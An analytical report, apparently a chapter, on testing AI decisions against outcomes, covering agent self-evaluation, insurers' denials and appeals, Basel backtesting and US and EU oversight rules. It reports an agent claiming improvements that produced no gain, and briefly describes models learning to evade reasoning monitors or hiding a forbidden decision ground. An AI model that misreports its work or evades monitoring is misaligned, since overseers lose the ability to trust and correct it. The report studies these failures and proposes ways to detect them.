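A judge can also fail because the information it needs isn't in the text. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an AI agent that edited a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors. A program that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text.

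The agent made six changes in each run, and the researchers compared three ways of deciding which to keep. One accepted the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement, another used a stronger model's judgment, and the third measured sign-ups. They ran each method three times, for a total of 54 changes. The agent claimed that all 54 were improvements, but 30 of them (56%) produced no gain.

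The stronger model had plenty to read: the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that might put visitors off. The reported rates correspond to these results for its 18 changes:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 changes that raised sign-ups | 5 | 3 |
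| 10 changes that did not | 4 | 6 |

Of the nine changes that the judge accepted, four (44%) reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements (37.5%). If it had picked nine changes at random, it would have done at least this well about 32% of the time. In one case it approved a new headline section and a list of benefits, calling them a clean change that would make signing up easier, but they made the page larger and sign-ups fell by 23.

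These errors added up because each accepted change became the starting point for the next. The site started with an average of 33 sign-ups and finished with 77 when changes were accepted on the agent's word, 87 with the judge and 113 with measurement. In one run that relied on the agent's word, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added testimonials and similar features, and sign-ups fell to 91 while the agent continued to report progress.

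Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a task in which success was visible in the text. The site had to meet five written requirements, including exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. This time, the same judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every one that did not. Half of the changes that the agent called improvements still achieved nothing. The judge could therefore read carefully, and it had trouble in the main task because nothing it read showed how visitors would respond.

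This is a small pilot, with one main task, one agent model and three runs of each arrangement. With only nine accepted changes, the 95% range for the judge's 44% is about 19% to 73%, even if we treat the changes as independent. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance but had not completed their procedure for freezing the plan. They also changed the definition of a failure, which originally covered only changes with exactly zero effect. Under the original definition, none of the accepted changes would have counted as a failure, because the bad ones all did harm.

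The simulation also makes the judge's task harder than it might be in reality. The researchers chose the formula for sign-ups, and a judge that thought testimonials attract customers had no way to learn that these simulated visitors disliked the extra length. Park and Choi reply that real online experiments often refute plausible ideas, citing reports that about two-thirds fail to improve results. These reports support the direction of their finding, but not the particular error rates.

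Measurement looked better partly because of how the experiment was set up. The measurement rule accepted a change only if sign-ups rose, so by definition it could not accept a harmful one, and the simulator gave exact results immediately. Our lender would have to wait a year for results that were partly due to chance. The measure can also be wrong. When the agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified users, and a real business might well agree.

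### What reading rationales does well

The layoffs example resembles the main website task, because the rationale doesn't show how borrowers will behave. But many of a lender's other questions resemble the control task, where the text and the file contain everything a reader needs.

For instance, a rationale might include the sentence "recently divorced, so income may fall". US law forbids creditors to discriminate by marital status, so that sentence alone is reason to investigate, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Another rationale might include "no missed payments" when the file lists two. A third might include the claim that a loan is within policy when the repayments would take 45% of the borrower's income and the lender's limit is 40%. Staff can find each of these faults on the day of the decision, while the first default takes about five months to appear.

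Huang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their trading system. When Gemini 2.5 Flash made the final choice, three of six runs failed because it picked a share that was not on the permitted list. Anyone can detect this error by checking the choice against the list, without knowing how the share later performed.

Outcomes might never reveal such faults. A borrower whose loan broke the 40% limit may repay it in full, and the 4,000 applicants refused each quarter have no repayment record. Their refusals do come with rationales, so reading the rationales is especially useful for decisions that can't be checked against outcomes.

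If 1% of rationales mention a forbidden ground, staff who read 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the ground affects 1% of decisions and the AI mentions it in only a quarter of those, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, staff would need to read about 1,200 for the same chance. Finding no such rationale in a sample is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, although finding one is strong evidence that there is.

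That evidence becomes weaker still if the lender trains its AI to pass the check. Park and Choi cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model in training can learn to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. The lender's AI might stop mentioning divorce but continue to refuse divorced applicants. To test for this, the lender can change only the marital status in a set of stored applications, run them through the AI again and count how many decisions change.

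## What the records of deployed systems show

Private Medicare Advantage plans provide one of the largest public records of decisions and later reversals. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before receiving certain services, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, and the recorded outcome is whether the insurer overturns its denial. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published totals combine its work with that of human reviewers.

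### Denials and appeals

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. A partial denial might mean approving 10 therapy sessions when a doctor requested 14. KFF calculated that patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

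In 2025, by contrast, insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) prior authorization requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). But these figures cover only six large insurers, with 69% of members, and the 67% excludes urgent requests.

KFF also weighted the 2025 figures by membership, which gives a higher denial rate than counting every request equally because insurers that require approval for more services tend to deny a smaller share of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%, so both denied about 13 requests per 100 members. If the two had equal memberships, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but about 6.4% weighted by requests. The drop in the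 overturn rate from 81% to 67% is therefore weak evidence that insurers' first decisions improved.

Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials from 2024, which was 9.3% of all denials that year. Nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials, so it is unknown whether insurers would have overturned them, just as a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The overturn rate for all denials could range from 9.3%, if insurers would have upheld every unappealed denial, to 97.8%, if they would have overturned every one.

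The table shows the same calculation for four sets of figures. The last row uses allegations from a lawsuit discussed below.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Possible overturn rate if patients had appealed every denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
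| UnitedHealth's nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to nearly 100% |

Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, since a doctor who thinks a denial was justified has little reason to contest it. But some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't understand the process, and the appeals record can't show how many.

Reviewing a random sample of all denials can show how often they are wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's watchdog, HHS OIG, examined 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's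 coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. If we treat the 250 as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 17%.

KFF reports that in the same year patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. If all the overturned denials were among the 13% that met the rules, another 7% of all denials were wrong but not overturned, equal to about 8% of the denials that nobody appealed. Even if none were, the figure would be only about 14%. This comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and 15 insurers, while the appeals data cover all insurers for the whole year.

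The overturn rate therefore greatly overstated how often insurers were wrong. But by the same figures, appeals corrected at most about 6 in 13 wrongful denials, so an insurer that counted only overturned appeals would have missed more than half of its mistakes.

### What an overturned denial measures

An overturned denial may still have been right on the evidence the insurer had, if the first request lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. But HHS OIG found that some insurers asked for more documents when the file already contained enough to justify the treatment.

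The appeal system also affects how often denials are overturned. KFF cites a suggestion by HHS OIG that Medicare Advantage insurers may look harder at appeals because the denials they uphold automatically go to independent review. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through HealthCare.gov. The other two markets have no automatic external review, but the three markets also differ in their patients and services, so the figures can't isolate the effect of that review.

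Even a review of the complete file depends on what counts as a mistake. In 2019, some insurers refused advanced scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's rules did not require the X-ray, so HHS OIG counted these requests as meeting the rules, but the official guidance was not detailed enough to settle whether insurers could add such a condition. Under a later federal rule that applies to coverage from 2024, prior authorisation can't make Medicare Advantage coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare, though insurers may still consider other criteria where Medicare's own are incomplete. Insurers would now find some of their 2019 denials harder to defend, so the 13% is not a reliable estimate for today.

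HHS OIG's sample also shows that insurers make mistakes without AI. Of 250 denied payment requests for care that patients had already received, an estimated 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of these were denied because a person overlooked something, such as a document, or because staff had not programmed or updated the claims system correctly. An insurer that introduces an AI should compare the AI's error rate with that of the process it replaces.

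### Skilled nursing denials

Federal records on skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, come closer to covering a particular AI system. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to 19 insurers for admission to these facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

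Half of the requests went to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or doctors appealed.

naviHealth was not unusual in having most of its appealed denials overturned. It issued about 58% of the denials, so if people appealed its denials as often as other denials, about 92% of the other appealed denials must have been overturned. Its higher denial rate may also partly reflect the patients it handled. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from other people. A contractor with a larger share of nursing-home residents would therefore deny a larger share of requests even if it applied the same standards.

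HHS OIG concludes that some patients did not at first get care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are a concern. LeadingAge, a trade body for care providers, goes further in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, saying that the initial decisions were often wrong. That may be true, but 82% of the denials were never appealed, and the appealed ones were not a random sample.

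UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that were appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or the insurer grants nearly every appeal regardless of merit. If it grants them regardless of merit, the outcome of an appeal is almost no evidence of whether the denial was right, and an AI trained on these outcomes would learn little except to approve any request that someone might appeal.

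The public record also arrives late. HHS OIG published its findings on June 2019 denials almost three years later, and its findings on June 2024 denials two years later. By then, an insurer may have replaced the software or changed how its staff use it.

### The allegations about nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a September 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for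 nearly a year of care, until he died.

*Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. No trial has tested either figure. If both are correct, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18 of those appeals, which doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

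The newsletter also says that the errors are overwhelmingly denials of necessary care. An appeals record would give that impression even if it were false, because appeals review only denials.

The 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's denials does not confirm the 90% figure either. The 97% is a federal figure for requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, while the plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care that had already begun. High overturn rates also predate UnitedHealth's use of the tool, which the company says began in July 2019. HHS OIG reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016.

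NaviHealth can also deny many requests without nH Predict. Becker's reports that it refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), accepted evidence from UnitedHealth that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility. Those denial rates must have some other cause, such as different patients or stricter admission rules.

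### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make its coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest what care patients should receive and to help families and doctors plan what comes next (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In court, the company has called the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise." The court left that question for later in the case.

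If UnitedHealth is right, the overturned denials are evidence about its medical directors' decisions, which the tool may have influenced a lot or hardly at all. To find out how much, an investigator would need to know how often the directors departed from the tool's estimate and what happened to the patients when they did.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. This suggests that the algorithm strongly influenced when payment stopped, even if a medical director signed every denial.

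Such a target would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If the tool projects 20 days and the insurer therefore stops paying on day 20, the prediction matches the payment records exactly, whether or not the patient was ready to go home. A fair test would need a measure the insurer did not control, such as an independent doctor's assessment of the patient on day 20.

UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019, according to a 2024 Senate report cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. This suggests that UnitedHealth's decisions or the requests it received had changed. The increase doesn't show whether the additional denials were wrong. It also doesn't show whether the contractor or the tool was responsible, because UnitedHealth introduced them together.

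### What the case could establish

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

A verdict might therefore leave the accuracy of the denials unresolved. The plaintiffs might prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. UnitedHealth might show that physicians made every decision, even if many of those decisions were bad. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) also proposes a measure of damages that doesn't depend on the error rate, which is the extra amount that members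 allegedly paid for plans that were worth less because of nH Predict.

The documents in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm may be more informative than the verdict. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The order also covers performance reviews and pay for staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, which could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded them for following the algorithm. Much of the material goes back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after the company adopted the tool.

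However, the court did not require UnitedHealth to provide the tool's data, rules or source code. Without them, outside experts can't rerun nH Predict on old cases and would have to rely on the projections that staff saved at the time.

The parties are still gathering evidence. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class on behalf of other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators, and the plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long.

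### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

The external check of the Epic Sepsis Model produced a more useful record than insurance appeals do, because researchers also identified sepsis in patients for whom the model raised no alert. A hospital that investigated only the alerts could have counted the false alarms but not the patients the model missed. HHS OIG's sample of 250 denials was a step towards the same kind of record for insurers, although it left out approvals and did not separate AI decisions from human ones.

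In lending, an outside researcher can more easily test a model on old loans than follow the loans that a deployed AI approved. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) tests a system that regularly retrains competing credit models and keeps the best one, using data on peer-to-peer, business and car loans. The paper notes that, with the usual 12-month outcome window, even the newest usable loans are a year old when the model goes live. It also criticises the many studies that test a model on loans from the same period as its training data, which can make the model look more accurate than it will be later. *PDx* reduces that problem by testing on newer loans. But lenders had already chosen those borrowers, so the results are not a record of how borrowers chosen by the new system repaid.

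No public record yet appears to follow a language-model agent's loan or claims decisions through to their eventual outcomes. The trading experiments come closest, but their agents traded simulated money and had results within days or months. The Medicare Advantage totals cover real decisions, but they don't show which ones involved a language model or any other AI.

More data on AI in claims may come from traditional Medicare, where CMS began testing AI and other technology in January 2026 for prior authorisation of selected services in six states. CMS is also testing how to collect more detailed Medicare Advantage data, by plan and type of service, and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. HHS OIG wants CMS to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. That would allow much better comparisons between naviHealth and other reviewers. But a contractor may use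 AI for some requests and staff for others, so judging the AI would also require a record of what it recommended in each case and whether a person changed the decision.

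## What regulators require of outcome testing

Few regulators specify in advance what must happen when a model's predictions turn out badly. The Basel Committee did so in 1996 for the models banks use to forecast trading losses. A bank learns the outcome of such a forecast the next day, so a supervisor can count a year of results before a lender knows how its first group of loans turned out. The rules on lending and insurance leave far more for firms and their examiners to decide.

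### Counting losses beyond the forecast

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies must hold capital, which is funding from its owners that can absorb losses. With its supervisor's permission, the bank can use its own model to calculate how much it needs. Each day the model estimates a value-at-risk, the loss that the bank is expected to exceed on only 1% of days. If the value-at-risk is 10 million dollars and the bank loses 12 million the next day, that day is an "exception".

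Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model should average 2.5. The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and determines a multiplier, which the bank applies to the model's estimate of risk when it calculates its capital. The older multipliers in this table come from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and the newer ones come from its *Internal models approach*, which calls the yellow zone amber.

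| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers are half as large because they apply to a different measure of risk, but the penalties have hardly changed. In both versions, five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% and ten raise it by a third.

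The 13% comes from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that losses exceeded the forecast on 2% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the forecasts would have to be about 13% higher to bring the share of days with exceptions back to 1%. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the Committee acknowledged that a bank might need a larger increase.

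National regulators put the Committee's standards into their own rules. For example, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) has adopted the same boundaries in its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*.

### How often the test is wrong

If the model is correct and each day is independent of the others, the chance of leaving the green zone is

P(5 or more exceptions) = 1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4,

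which is 10.8%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes the same calculation for models that underestimate risk. Its figures give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days with losses beyond the forecast | Green | Yellow | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
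| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with a correct model, tested this way once a year, would have about a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten years. Yet a model that produced exceptions at twice the intended rate would stay in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee found no single cut-off that avoided both mistakes, so it created a middle zone for results that either a good or a bad model could produce.

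In 1996, the Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the higher multiplier only if it showed that its model was sound. It might do so by testing each part of its trading business separately, or by showing that the exceptions came from sudden market volatility that nearly every model would have missed. If a mistake in the bank's systems caused the exceptions, such as a foreign office reporting its positions incorrectly, the increase was supposed to apply. Under the current version, the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in this zone, and the number of exceptions generally guides its size.

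The consequences are strictest in the red zone, where the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may also forbid the bank to use the model. Under the 1996 version, a sudden change in markets that caused many exceptions at once could excuse the bank, but only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

Regulators also set limits for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The bank must then calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standard method. To regain that right, the desk needs a year of results within those limits, and its model must closely reproduce the daily profits and losses that the bank calculates with its main pricing systems. The limits are generous. A desk whose losses exceeded the 99% forecast on 5% of days would still have about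 a 52% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

### Why loans are harder to test this way

The Basel test counts a day as an exception if its forecast or trading result is unavailable, so a bank gains nothing by losing the data. A lender can't apply the same rule and count its 4,000 refused applicants as defaults, because most of them might have repaid.

A bank could avoid exceptions by forecasting enormous losses every day, but those forecasts would directly increase its capital requirement. A test that counts only defaults has no similar penalty for excessive caution, so a lender could improve its result by refusing good borrowers.

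The assumption of independent results is a bigger problem. The Committee's method for other sample sizes would put our lender's cohort of 6,000 loans in the yellow zone at 265 defaults and in the red zone at about 298. A correct model would reach the red zone in about 1 in 10,000 cohorts if borrowers defaulted independently, but in about 8% of cohorts if the correlation between loans were just 0.001. Trading results can be correlated too, and the Committee warned that a single market upheaval could cause several exceptions.

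### The 2011 guidance on back-testing

US supervisors have relied on guidance instead of a formula for credit models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued this guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 defined back-testing as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to build the model. The outcomes had to cover the same length of time as the forecast, so a lender that predicted defaults over 12 months had to compare its predictions with 12 months of outcomes.

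A bank would normally start with an expected range, such as 210 to 270 defaults among 6,000 loans. If the actual number fell outside that range, its staff should investigate whether the model had omitted an important factor or misrepresented how the factors interacted, or whether the difference was due to chance. The agencies cautioned that the results would not always be clear.

The agencies also recognised that back-testing a model with a long forecast horizon takes a long time. They therefore said banks should use "early warning" metrics soon after introducing a model and follow trends in its performance. Our lender could track missed payments early in a loan. The agencies stressed, however, that such tools "are not substitutes for back-testing".

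A bank that adjusted its model was supposed to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it could replace the old one. The agencies also warned that a model's users may think it carries little risk just because its results have been favourable. Users are less likely to question a mistake that benefits them, so banks should seek criticism from outside the business unit.

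SR 11-7 let each bank choose its own limits for acceptable error and had no equivalent of the red zone. If outcomes consistently fell outside those limits, the bank was expected to adjust or redevelop the model. Risk-control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict the model's use, but the bank decided how far to restrict it.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still recommends outcomes analysis, including for models a bank buys from other companies, but its language is weaker. Under the old guidance, changes to a model were "warranted" when its results stayed outside the bank's limits, whereas now they "may be warranted". The agencies also dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year, and the new section on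 outcomes analysis doesn't mention early-warning metrics.

SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. A high default rate might prompt them to look for such problems, but it has no automatic consequence.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

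The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that predicts a 4% default risk, but not an AI agent that reads the application, reaches the same prediction and writes a rationale. If the agent makes decisions using a statistical model's prediction, the guidance covers only the statistical model.

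Novelty may be a good reason to exempt a system from detailed rules written for older models, but it is a weaker reason to exempt it from outcomes analysis, because a bank can compare predicted and actual defaults without knowing how the system works. A new kind of system also has a shorter record, so its early results are especially valuable. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management.

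### The unanswered questions about AI agents

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan in mid-May, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. It is unclear whether they will ask how banks compare AI decisions with outcomes.

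The FDIC has published a request about its examinations of banks' information technology, separate from the promised request on model risk. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments. The request mentions agentic AI as part of a changing threat landscape.

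Supervisors have asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carried reporting by Reuters. These questions are mainly about control, and a bank could answer them all well without knowing whether its agent had approved good loans.

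The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions, and its 16 components include performance monitoring and testing. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners should judge AI mainly by its autonomy, the possible consequences of its actions and the quality of human oversight. The OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes when someone updates the model or its instructions.

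That is a good argument for continued outcome testing, but the framework doesn't require it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC created no new enforceable standards and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. An examiner could use it to ask about an AI agent's poor loan results, but it sets no fixed penalty for them.

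### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of some of the same systems. It classifies as high-risk AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except for fraud detection, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A system that only decides insurance claims does not fit that description.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the AI, to operate a post-market monitoring system. The provider must collect and analyse data on the AI's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the AI still meets the Act's requirements. Banks and insurers can build this monitoring into the governance systems they already have under EU financial law.

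If a lender buys its AI from another company, that company must monitor the system, but the lender has the repayment records. The Act therefore also requires users of high-risk AI to monitor its operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. For a credit system, this will work well only if the lender agrees to share outcomes for the whole outcome window.

Article 72 has no equivalent of the Basel zones. A bad record first leads to an assessment of whether the AI still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. If the provider has reason to think it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to correct the problem or to withdraw, disable or recall the system. The Act doesn't specify how many unexpected defaults are too many.

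These rules do not yet apply to credit or insurance. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Even if a lender starts monitoring on the day the rules apply, its first cohort of loans under them will not have 12 months of outcomes until after December 2028.

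### Insurance in the United States

US states regulate most insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023, the association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. It covers claims as well as underwriting and pricing, so it applies to some systems that the EU's high-risk category leaves out.

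Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI. The programme should include testing and checks for "model drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. Regulators can ask for the results during an investigation or examination. But the bulletin does not set a maximum error rate or require insurers to check a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

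The association has also developed an AI evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that some states began to pilot in 2026. Examiners can use it to learn how widely an insurer uses AI, how the insurer manages the risks, and what data and high-risk systems it relies on. The answers can help examiners decide where to look more closely, but the tool does not produce a score that limits what an AI may do.

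If an insurer overturned 80% of appealed denials, neither document would automatically restrict its AI. A regulator could open an examination and ask for the claim files. Any penalty would depend on whether the insurer had broken state law, such as the rules against unfair claims practices, which apply whether a person or an AI made the decision.

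## Using outcome results to widen or withdraw an AI system's authority

US rules specify no loan default rate at which a lender must restrict its AI, so a lender that wants such a limit has to set its own. Our lender could expand the AI's authority in steps, from giving advice, to a small pilot, to the full volume of 2,000 loans a month, and decide in advance what result each step requires.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes this kind of design for AI agents that assist professionals. An agent gains authority over a task only if people have to correct its work less often than before and someone explicitly approves the change. It loses authority automatically when its work gets worse. This asymmetry also suits a lender, because wrongly giving an agent authority can produce thousands of bad loans before anyone notices, while wrongly removing it returns the work to staff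 who already know how to do it. The paper comes from a company, Pheo, and its small pilot measured the quality of an AI's answers, not whether the rule for granting authority works.

### A gate in four steps

For our lender, the gate might look like this:

| | Advice only | Capped pilot | Wider authority | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AI may** | Recommend | Approve 200 loans a month | Approve 2,000 loans a month | Recommend |
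| **Outcome measure** | Defaults on staff-approved loans that the AI also recommended | Defaults on the AI's loans | Defaults in each quarterly cohort | As for advice only, with a corrected AI |
| **Minimum matured loans** | 1,180 | 1,180 | 6,000 | 1,180 |
| **Threshold** | 51 or fewer: start pilot | 51 or fewer: widen; 59 or more: withdraw | 306 or more: withdraw | 51 or fewer: restart pilot |
| **Too little evidence** | Stay | Stay at 200 a month | Return to 200 a month | Stay |

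At every step, loan-servicing staff record the outcomes without knowing whether the AI or an underwriter approved the loan. The head of risk can delay a promotion or withdraw authority early, but nobody can promote the AI without the required result. The lender might allow one exception in advance, letting the head of risk return a failing AI to the pilot, rather than to an advice-only role, if the underwriters' loans from the same months did just as badly.

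During the advice stage, underwriters should decide before they see the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't affect which loans are made. This stage takes about 13 months, nearly all of it waiting, and it can't test the AI on applicants the underwriters refused. Running the AI on old applications could shorten the stage.

The pilot has two thresholds because a result can be too good to justify withdrawal but not good enough to justify promotion. If borrowers default independently, the chances of each result among 1,180 loans are:

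| True default rate | 51 or fewer | 52 to 58 | 59 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 5.5% | 4% | 17% | 79% |

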